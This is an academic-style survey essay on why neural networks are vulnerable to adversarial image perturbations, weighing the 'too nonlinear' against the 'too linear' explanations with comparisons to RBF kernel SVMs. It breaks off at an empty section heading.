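# Nonlinearity and the fragility of neural networks: the comparison with kernel support vector machines

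## Adversarial perturbations, neural networks and kernel machines

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that AlexNet, a prominent image-recognition network of the time, had classified correctly. AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs as ostriches. Such failures also occur outside the laboratory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention perturbed images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

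Researchers disagree about why neural networks fail in this way. One early explanation was the network's nonlinearity, meaning that its output does not change in proportion to its input. Another was that the network is not nonlinear enough. A natural test case for both is the kernel support vector machine (kernel SVM), an older kind of classifier that scores an input by its similarity to training examples. Kernel SVMs are also nonlinear, but they often score higher than networks on measures of robustness, as Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026).

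### Budgets, accuracy and margin

A classifier computes a score for each class from an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. It predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x and succeeds if the classifier predicts the wrong class for x + δ.

The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change the attacker may make. Most experiments measure it in either the max norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a max-norm budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. In a 28-by-28 image, changing all 784 pixels by that much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88. A Euclidean budget of 0.88 allows this perturbation, but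 it also allows the attacker to change only one pixel, from black to almost white. A model can therefore do well under one norm and badly under the other.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. The two are equal at a budget of zero, and robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Experimenters cannot try every possible δ, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

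The margin of a data point is its distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. For a correctly classified point, this is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples as the sign of a poor margin. This is close to a restatement, because robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test points that are correctly classified and have a margin above ε, so the open question is what makes the margin small.

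### How attacks find a perturbation

Most attacks search for the δ within the budget that maximises a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter.

The cheapest attack uses that gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

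δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and y the correct label. Each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier this is the worst possible max-norm perturbation, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. For other models it is an approximation. If the score curves between x and the edge of the budget, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the score at the edge. One step therefore tends to understate how vulnerable a model is, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes.

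Projected gradient descent addresses this by taking many small steps. After each step, the attacker moves the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point if it has exceeded the budget, then recomputes the gradient. Under the max norm, moving it back means clipping each pixel's change to between -ε and ε. Yadav and colleagues ran 100 steps of size ε/10 in one of their attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used the same procedure for adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed against its current weights.

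Iterated attacks need a differentiable score, but nothing specific to neural networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the same method of gradient steps and projection against both SVMs and neural networks. They also pointed out that the descent can stall in a flat region far from any data without crossing the decision boundary. To counter this, they added a term that moves the attack towards regions where examples of the other class are dense.

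A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient by adding a small random pattern of pluses and minuses to the image, subtracting the same pattern from the original image, comparing the two losses, and averaging over many patterns. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and attack it, in the hope that the perturbation also works on the target model. Biggio and colleagues simulated the second type of attacker. Black-box attacks are usually weaker, but they help detect gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack.

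### The neural network

The networks in this debate are mostly feed-forward classifiers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative values with zero. The last layer keeps negative values and outputs one score per class. A convolutional network uses the same operations, but applies small filters at every position of the image instead of connecting every pixel to every unit.

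Training starts from random weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss, usually on small random batches of the data. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so larger scores for the correct class always reduce it further. The problem is also non-convex, so it can have many separate solutions, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

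A ReLU outputs zero when it is off and its input when it is on. As long as no unit in the network switches, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions, and the slope of each score is constant within a region and changes at the borders.

### The kernel SVM

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, computes f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b and predicts the sign. An SVM trains such a classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once a point lies on the correct side with some room to spare. A kernel SVM first maps each input to a feature vector Φ(x), often in a space of very many or infinitely many dimensions, and fits the linear classifier there. In the form given by Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, training minimises

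½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training points and C sets the price of errors relative to the penalty on the size of w. The problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minima for a solver to get stuck in. Nar and colleagues draw the consequence that the choice of optimiser has no influence on the final classifier, which is far from true of networks.

Nobody has to compute Φ(x). The training problem involves only inner products, and a kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ supplies them directly as a measure of similarity. By a result known as the representer theorem, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes as fundamental to kernel methods, the best function is a combination of kernels centred on the training points, however large the feature space is. For the SVM this gives

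f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

with each weight aᵢ between 0 and C. Points that lie comfortably on the correct side get a weight of zero. The remainder are the support vectors.

The kernel that matters most here is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The length scale σ is the distance over which similarity fades. Identical inputs have similarity 1, which falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and about 0.01 at 3σ. Conventions for the kernel's width vary. For example, Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, write the kernel with a precision γ = 1/(2σ²) and define its width as √(2/γ), which is 2σ.

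Training an SVM maximises the margin in feature space, but an attacker perturbs points in input space. For the RBF kernel, the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖/σ, so the score f(x) can change by at most ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖/σ. An attacker must therefore move a point by a Euclidean distance of at least σ|f(x)|/‖w‖ to flip its label. The norm penalty limits ‖w‖ and so gives some protection. A wider kernel is not necessarily safer, because changing σ also changes the learned w.

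*Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) uses "SVM" for any method that combines a loss with a kernel norm penalty. In comparisons with neural networks, the name usually refers only to the version with hinge loss, and the versions with cross-entropy and squared loss are called kernel logistic regression and kernel ridge regression, respectively.

### Four meanings of "nonlinear"

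In the simplest sense, a model is nonlinear if its score is not a linear function of the input. ReLU networks and RBF SVMs are both nonlinear in this sense. An RBF SVM is linear in feature space and in its weights aᵢ, but not in the pixels. We therefore cannot use this definition to rank the two models by how nonlinear they are.

"Nonlinear" can also mean strongly curved near the data, which can be measured by how far the score at x + δ departs from the linear approximation at x. This departure depends on the perturbation budget as well as the model. An RBF SVM whose length scale is many times the budget is almost linear over the distances available to the attacker, even though its formula is a weighted sum of exponentials.

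Some authors instead count a network's linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie on different pieces, and that the fast gradient sign direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The count does not apply to an RBF SVM, which has no linear pieces. A network with a high count may also be close to linear, because the slope may barely change from one piece to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's scores along an attack direction, found the lines "conspicuously piecewise linear", and took this as evidence of the network's linearity.

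Finally, a nonlinear model may be local, meaning that its score approaches a constant far from the training points. An RBF SVM is local because its kernel similarities approach zero far from every support vector, so the score approaches the bias term b. A ReLU network's score usually keeps rising or falling linearly as the input moves farther in a fixed direction. Goodfellow and colleagues described this contrast when they wrote that linear units respond to every input in a certain direction, while RBF units respond only near a specific point.

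Positions in the debate often rely on different meanings of "nonlinear". Szegedy and colleagues called a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input, and reported that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods fails for deep networks. Their claim is about abrupt change close to the data. The reply that networks are "too linear, rather than too nonlinear" is about how straight the function is along a direction and its lack of locality. The two claims contradict each other less than they seem to, because a function could have many pieces, change steeply near the data and still fail to fade with distance from it.

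### From a gap to a cause

One argument holds that a lack of nonlinearity makes neural networks fragile, since SVMs are both more nonlinear and more robust. Nar and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Goodfellow and colleagues. That attribution needs correcting, because the 2014 experiments used shallow RBF networks, which are closely related to RBF SVMs but are not SVMs. These networks still misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits, with very low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also present other evidence for the role of linearity.

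Nar and colleagues' objection does not depend on who made the inference. Networks and SVMs differ in many ways besides nonlinearity, and any of those differences might be responsible for the networks' fragility.

| | ReLU network | RBF kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Function class | Layers of weighted sums and ReLUs | One weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on training points |
| Features | Change during training | Fixed in advance by the kernel |
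| Loss | Cross-entropy, which keeps falling as scores grow | Hinge, which is zero once y f(x) reaches 1 |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent; the result depends on the start and the route | Any correct solver gives the same classifier |
| Regularisation | Often a penalty on the weights, plus any bias from the optimiser | Penalty on the norm of the function |
| Tuning | Depth, width, learning rate, weight penalty | Length scale and C |
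| Clean accuracy | Usually higher on complex images | Competitive on simpler data |

A very wide network whose weights barely change during training is an exception to the contrast in features, because it behaves like a machine with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The table includes clean accuracy because differences in it can distort a comparison of robustness. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, but no perturbation can change its predictions. Less extreme models can also trade accuracy for stability. Yadav and colleagues selected each model by its accuracy on clean validation data, but the models still differed in clean accuracy. Kernel logistic regression was among the most robust and had lower clean accuracy than almost all the others.

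Suppose that an SVM beats a network by 20 percentage points of robust accuracy. Its extra nonlinearity may have contributed all 20 points. Alternatively, the norm penalty may have contributed 25 and the nonlinearity may have taken away 5, in which case making the network more nonlinear would make it less robust. The gap is consistent with both explanations. Testing on more data sets would make the gap more credible but would do little to identify its cause, because the two models differ in the same ways on every data set.

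The word "nonlinear" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to locality, curvature or the number of linear pieces. An RBF SVM is more local than a ReLU network but may well be less curved near the data. Showing that SVMs are robust and local therefore gives no reason to think that a network would benefit from more curvature or more linear pieces.

A causal claim is about what happens when one property changes and the others stay fixed. The experiments that come closest to testing such a claim stay within one family of models, for example by changing a network's loss while keeping its architecture. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) did this by replacing loss functions, normalising quantities and constructing reference data sets to control one suspected cause at a time. Kernel machines allow similar changes. Kernel logistic regression, for example, uses the cross-entropy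 loss of a network but keeps the features fixed. Even within one family, it is hard to change only one property. Shortening the length scale of an RBF kernel makes the classifier more local, but it can also make it more curved, change its clean accuracy, and flatten the gradients that an attack needs.

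## The view that networks are fragile because they are too nonlinear

The nonlinearity explanation goes back to the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, although later authors present the paper's claim as firmer than it is.

### The original search

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

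Here f is the predicted label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), which trades the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, and searched over c for a small change that produced the wrong label. The method finds the true minimum if the loss is convex, but a network's loss is not, so the result is only an approximation and even smaller changes may exist.

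The search succeeded on every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For AlexNet the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. They also trained six models on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, and recorded the average distortion that brought accuracy on the training digits down to zero:

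| Model | Test error on clean digits | Distortion for zero accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two ordinary networks on the same digits, even though it was larger than the distortions that had made them fail.

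### The pocket hypothesis

It is puzzling that a network can classify over 98% of new digits correctly and still have a misclassified input right next to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Their "possible explanation" was that the set of such inputs has extremely low probability but is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one can be found near virtually every test case.

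Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers incorrectly. A real number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier scores perfectly on a random test set. But every test point has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier mislabels all of them.

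The analogy cannot be literally true of a neural network. A network's scores are continuous, so if the correct class has strictly the highest score at x, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around x, and that ball contains no errors. The hypothesis must instead mean that errors are scattered so finely that nearly every image has one within a small distance.

This view also leaves out a mechanism. Tanay and Griffin asked why a network would learn such a strange rule, and wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested high nonlinearity as the answer. Szegedy and colleagues did not quite do so in their 2013 paper. They mentioned high nonlinearity in a passage about how networks generalise to distant inputs, but never named it as the cause of adversarial examples, and they acknowledged that how often such examples occur is poorly understood. Goodfellow and colleagues more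 carefully attributed the appeal to "extreme nonlinearity" to unnamed "speculative explanations".

Still, the idea that nonlinearity creates the pockets is reasonable. Training only constrains a function at the training points. A linear classifier has so few ways to vary that these constraints largely fix its behaviour everywhere else. A very flexible function could fit the same points and also have a narrow spike between them. The spike would not change the training loss and, if narrow enough, would hardly change test accuracy. Slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), make much the same point, that there are big gaps around every training image and nothing in training rewards continuity at small scales.

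Deep networks also have the necessary flexibility. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that the curvature of a decision boundary can grow exponentially with depth. But the analysis concerns networks with random weights, so it doesn't establish that training produces such highly curved boundaries.

Researchers have tested four predictions that would hold if accidental spikes fully explained adversarial examples. Linear classifiers would be safe from them, adding a little noise to an adversarial image would restore the correct classification, separately trained networks would fail on different inputs, and averaging many networks would cancel the errors.

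### Linear classifiers also fail

A linear classifier cannot have pockets, because the set of inputs it assigns to each class is convex. Yet the linear model with the weak penalty in the table above failed at a distortion of 0.062, between the values for the two ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness with the fast gradient sign method. With each pixel changed by at most 0.25, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed MNIST digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong.

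Linear models also have adversarial examples, so nonlinearity is not a necessary cause of them. It could still be a contributing cause, meaning that more of it makes a model less robust when other things stay the same. Similarly, people who have never smoked can get lung cancer, but smoking still causes lung cancer. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) conflates necessary and contributing causes when it credits Goodfellow and colleagues with using linear models to show that nonlinearity "is not the cause".

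Linear models and deep networks may fail in different ways. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see. For a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, they look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbations that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible and look like noise. If these are different phenomena, we can learn little about why deep networks fail from the way linear classifiers do.

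Some weak evidence also suggests that the extra flexibility does harm. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) judged a linear classifier more robust on MNIST than a convolutional network. But the two models differed in much more than nonlinearity, and the linear one misclassified about 7.5% of clean digits, compared with 0.8% for the network.

### Adversarial inputs form large, connected regions

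To test whether adversarial images are isolated, Tabacof and Valle added random noise to them and checked whether the label changed. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and tried 100 noise samples per image at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move all the images out of the adversarial region. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

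Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many dimensions these regions have. For a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per digit that each caused an error. Random combinations of these perturbations, scaled to the same length, also caused errors 99% of the time. They allowed large perturbations, with a Euclidean length of up to 5, about three times the typical distortion in the 2013 experiments.

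Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the boundary was usually also close in the directions between these, so they concluded that adversarial examples are not isolated.

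Adversarial images also lie in the same connected regions as ordinary images given the same label, not in isolated pockets. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, took an ordinary image and an adversarial image to which a network gave the same label, and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. They found one for all 1,000 pairs they tried.

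The evidence that adversarial inputs are not isolated points is therefore strong. But they can still be rare, since a region of them can extend in dozens of directions and fill a negligible share of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Large adversarial regions also do not imply that the function is nearly linear, because strongly curved functions can have them too.

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, gives evidence that networks are far from linear around an image. Fort found single perturbations that, when added to about 160 images, sent each one to its own arbitrarily chosen class. A linear classifier could not generally be attacked this way, because adding the same perturbation to every image shifts all their scores by the same amounts. Fort then estimated how many class regions surround an image. If a random nearby point has a 1 in C chance of landing in the desired class,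 hitting n targets at once requires about Cⁿ regions to choose from. For 100 images and 1,000 classes, that is 10³⁰⁰. This is a toy calculation that treats the surroundings of different images as unrelated, and the perturbations were larger than the usual budget of 8/255. It still suggests that the picture of a finely divided space is partly right, even if many of the regions join up elsewhere.

### The same inputs fool separately trained models

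Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several extremely nonlinear models with excess capacity would mislabel the same unusual inputs in the same way. If the pockets of misclassified inputs were accidents of one training run, another run should produce them in different places.

Szegedy and colleagues had already tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. These perturbations move an image just past the first network's decision boundary, so the second network can still classify it correctly if its boundary is slightly different. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

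This is good evidence against the view that accidents of training cause fragility, but much weaker evidence against the view that nonlinearity does, because two networks that learn from similar data may learn similar curves. Fawzi and colleagues found that curvature is systematic, at least across images. They identified 200 directions in which the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network curved most strongly near 100 training images, and the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near images they had not used. The network was far more sensitive to noise within these directions than to noise outside them. The part of an adversarial perturbation that lay in these directions had 64% of the perturbation's total length, compared with 25% for random noise.

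Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so transfer is not universal. Proponents of the linear view offer a rival explanation of transfer, that different models learn similar weight directions.

### Averaging barely helps

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. Attacks on the whole ensemble at a budget of 0.25 produced an error rate of 91.1%, slightly higher than the 89.4% for a single network. Attacks computed against just one of the twelve still produced an 87.9% error rate on the ensemble.

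If the errors came from independent quirks, the other eleven networks should have outvoted the one under attack, so the test rules out such quirks as the main cause at this budget. It does not rule out a flaw shared by all twelve networks, which had the same architecture, training data and training method. If that combination reliably produces too much curvature in the same places, averaging will preserve it. Error rates near 90% also make it hard to detect a modest benefit, such as an increase in the smallest perturbation that works. Fort did find a benefit when the attacker had the harder task of redirecting multiple images to chosen classes with a single perturbation. The number of images that could be redirected fell as the number of averaged networks grew from one to ten.

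### The narrower claim about curvature

The version of the view that withstands these objections attributes fragility to strong curvature near the data rather than to pockets. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) write that standard networks often have "excess non-linearity" and that this makes them less robust. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) explain how curvature could reduce robustness.

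Suppose an attacker moves an image in a straight line. Let g be the initial slope of the loss, ν its curvature, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the label changes at the distance r where gr + ½νr² = c, which gives

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the attacker has to move the input a distance of 1 if there is no curvature, 0.5 if ν = 4, and 0.33 if ν = 12. The loss has the same initial slope in each case, but curvature makes it climb faster. In many dimensions, where g is the length of the gradient and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, the formula gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

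A ReLU network's scores have no curvature within a linear piece. To apply the argument to these networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure how much the gradient changes over a short but finite step, which captures the bends between pieces.

The formula compares losses with the same initial slope, and a steeper slope also shortens the distance. This matters for measurement, because multiplying a function by ten multiplies both its slope and its curvature by ten without making it any less linear. Srinivas and colleagues correct for this by dividing the size of the second derivative by the size of the first:

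C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

In this formula, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robustly trained networks have over a thousand times less curvature than ordinary ones, even by such a normalised measure.

That is a correlation, and robust training changes other things besides curvature. Experiments that alter curvature directly are more informative. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found that activation functions with too little curvature reduced robustness, as did those with too much.

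In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) found that RBF SVMs were more robust than both linear SVMs and convolutional networks on synthetic faces and digits. If nonlinearity as such made models fragile, the RBF SVMs should have been more fragile than the linear ones. The narrower claim about curvature is consistent with this result, because an RBF SVM with a long length scale is almost linear within the attacker's budget.

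## The view that networks are fragile because they are too linear

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite of the nonlinearity explanation, suggesting that networks may be fragile because they behave so much like linear classifiers. They reasoned that if linear classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, extreme nonlinearity is not needed to explain them.

### Many small changes add up

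A linear classifier's score is w · x + b, so a perturbation δ moves it by w · δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by

w · (ε sign(w)) = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With n pixels and weights of average size m, this equals εnm. A larger image adds more terms to the sum, but the change to each pixel stays the same.

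For a 28-by-28 image, a budget of 0.25, and weights that are all of size m, some positive and some negative, the attack moves the score by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the first is 28 times as effective. This explains why random noise was harmless in the 2013 experiments.

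In a linear classifier, a faint pattern that lines up with the weights can outweigh a much stronger pattern that does not. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in images. An 8-bit image discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255, so changes below that size should not affect a classifier's output, but a linear classifier adds them up across all the pixels.

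### From linear classifiers to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but designers tune them to stay mostly in the middle of their range, where they are nearly linear. If networks are nearly linear, a perturbation calculated from the gradient at a single point should fool them too. The fast gradient sign method came out of this prediction.

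The method is exact for logistic regression. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s, and the same budget also greatly increased errors on the task with all ten digits. The budget is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed the models images of pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

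| Model | Attacked digits misclassified | Average confidence in those mistakes | Noise images taken for a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%.

The maxout results fit the linear view, but they are weak evidence for it. A single gradient step succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the edge of the perturbation budget, which can happen with a curved function as well as a linear one. A more direct test is to measure how close to linear the scores are along the attack direction.

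### The RBF network

The RBF network is the main evidence for the claim that more nonlinear models would resist attack. Each of its outputs is roughly exp(−d²), where d is a scaled distance between the input and a centre learned for that class, so the output is large only near the centre.

The network was not an SVM, although Nar and colleagues treat it as one in their account. It had a single learned centre for each class instead of many support vectors. It could also give every class a low score, whereas an SVM always returns one of its labels, however far the input is from the training points.

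Goodfellow and colleagues listed RBF networks as "resistant to adversarial examples" in their summary, despite the 55.4% error rate. They meant that the network has low confidence when it is wrong. Its average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes and 60.6% on clean digits. Robust accuracy does not take confidence into account, and by that measure the RBF network scored at most 44.6%, still well above the maxout network's 10.6%. However, a single gradient step can badly understate the vulnerability of a strongly curved model. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no clean error rate for the RBF network, so some of the 55.4% may be digits it already got wrong without the attack.

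Low confidence is useful if a system can decline to answer. The average confidence on mistakes was 1.2%, so at most 12% of the mistakes could have had confidence of 10% or more, and a system that rejected every answer below 10% would have caught at least 88% of them. But an attacker who knew the threshold could search for mistakes above it, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported no such attack on the RBF network.

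The confidence figures are also on different scales. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely of ten digits always gets at least 10%, while the RBF network's outputs are separate and can all be close to zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the maxout network's softmax layer with independent outputs, its error rate on noise images fell from 98.35% to 68%. Some of the RBF network's advantage may therefore come from its output layer rather than its nonlinearity.

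They acknowledged that shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and tried to build deeper ones. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that ease of training conflicts with resistance to attack. I think the failures show only that gradient descent, as they used it, could not train these models. We can't tell from these failures how robust an accurate deep RBF network would be.

 

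A network built from linear pieces can also do much better than the table suggests. After adversarial training, a larger maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the attacked digits.

### Why one perturbation fools several models

The linear view may also explain why perturbations transfer between models. Suppose the angle between two linear classifiers' weight vectors has a cosine of 0.5. A perturbation along the first model's weights moves the second model's score half as far as the best perturbation of the same Euclidean length would. The attacker can make up for this by doubling the length. An approximate match in direction is therefore enough for transfer, which fits the 2013 finding that perturbations transferred much better after the experimenters scaled them up.

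Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different models have similar weights because they learn the same task from similar data. They also suggested that networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, which would explain why models often assign the same wrong label.

To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and showed them to softmax regression and the shallow RBF network. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When softmax regression was also wrong, it agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network also fooled softmax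 regression, and about 29% also fooled the RBF network.

The linear model's greater agreement supports the shared-direction account. But the RBF network's 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected if it chose at random among the nine wrong labels. It also predicted softmax regression's label 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The agreement may instead arise because some digits look alike, so that any reasonable classifier would mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Agreement rates on ordinary mistakes would help separate these explanations, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not report any. Tramèr and colleagues' variant of MNIST shows that the shared-direction account can't cover every data set.

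### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the dot-product argument accounts for only the perturbation's effect, w · δ, and leaves out the ordinary score, w · x. A larger image adds terms to both, and if they grow at the same rate, the larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. Linear SVMs had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

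They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier is not fragile. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point a person could not tell the class either. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". This example refutes that claim as worded, because the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

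The enlargement experiment is less conclusive, because interpolation mostly copies information already in the image. The weights stay aligned with the digit, so the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. If the weights had no relation to the image, their contributions to the score would largely cancel, and the score would grow only in proportion to √n. The attack's effect would still grow in proportion to n, so the attacker's advantage would grow with √n.

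A variation on the black-and-white problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 pixels are black in one class and white in the other, and each has a weight of 1. The two classes then have scores 100 apart, with the boundary 50 from each, so an attacker has to change each pixel by 0.5 to reach it. Now add 9,900 pixels of random noise with small stray weights, half of them 0.05 and half −0.05. On clean images, the noise moves the score by only about 1.4, so the classifier still makes almost no mistakes. But the absolute values of the weights now add up to 595, so the attacker needs to change each pixel by only 50/595, or about 0.08. With 99,900 noise pixels, a change of less than 0.01 is enough.

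Tanay and Griffin's objection refutes the claim that dimension alone makes a linear classifier fragile. Dimension can still matter, because an attacker can exploit extra inputs whenever the classifier gives them even small weights without good reason.

### Tilted boundaries

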